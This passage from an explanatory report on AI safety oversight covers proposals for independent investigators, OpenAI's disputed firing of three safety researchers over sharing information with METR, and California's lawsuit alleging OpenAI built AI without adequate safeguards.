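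Quick preliminary reports would reduce the delay, and investigators could read secret material without publishing it. If access were compulsory, a company could not avoid a critical investigator by declining to invite one, a problem that Wijk and colleagues described. The shortage of independent experts is the hardest objection to answer, because a new law would not create more of them.

State lawmakers have asked for something less formal, an industry-wide safety pact among AI companies. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, joined legislators from New York and Illinois in calling for it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

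### The dismissals and the lawsuit

Investigators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and thanked them for being forthcoming. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

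The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. A company can have good reasons to protect the details of its models, particularly after a security failure. But an employee who is unsure what counts as sensitive may now tell an investigator less, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Aviation's written terms for pilots reduce that kind of uncertainty. Anthropic's explicit permission for staff to share confidential information with METR also reduces it somewhat.

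On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Even allowing for hindsight, the state can cite what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June. The company's own wording may also matter, since it wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report that they "could have".

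The lawsuit may produce the evidence the August investigation lacked, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents about its safeguards and its decision to let the June test continue. It may also lead other companies to write "could" instead of "should" in their reports, or to publish no report at all.
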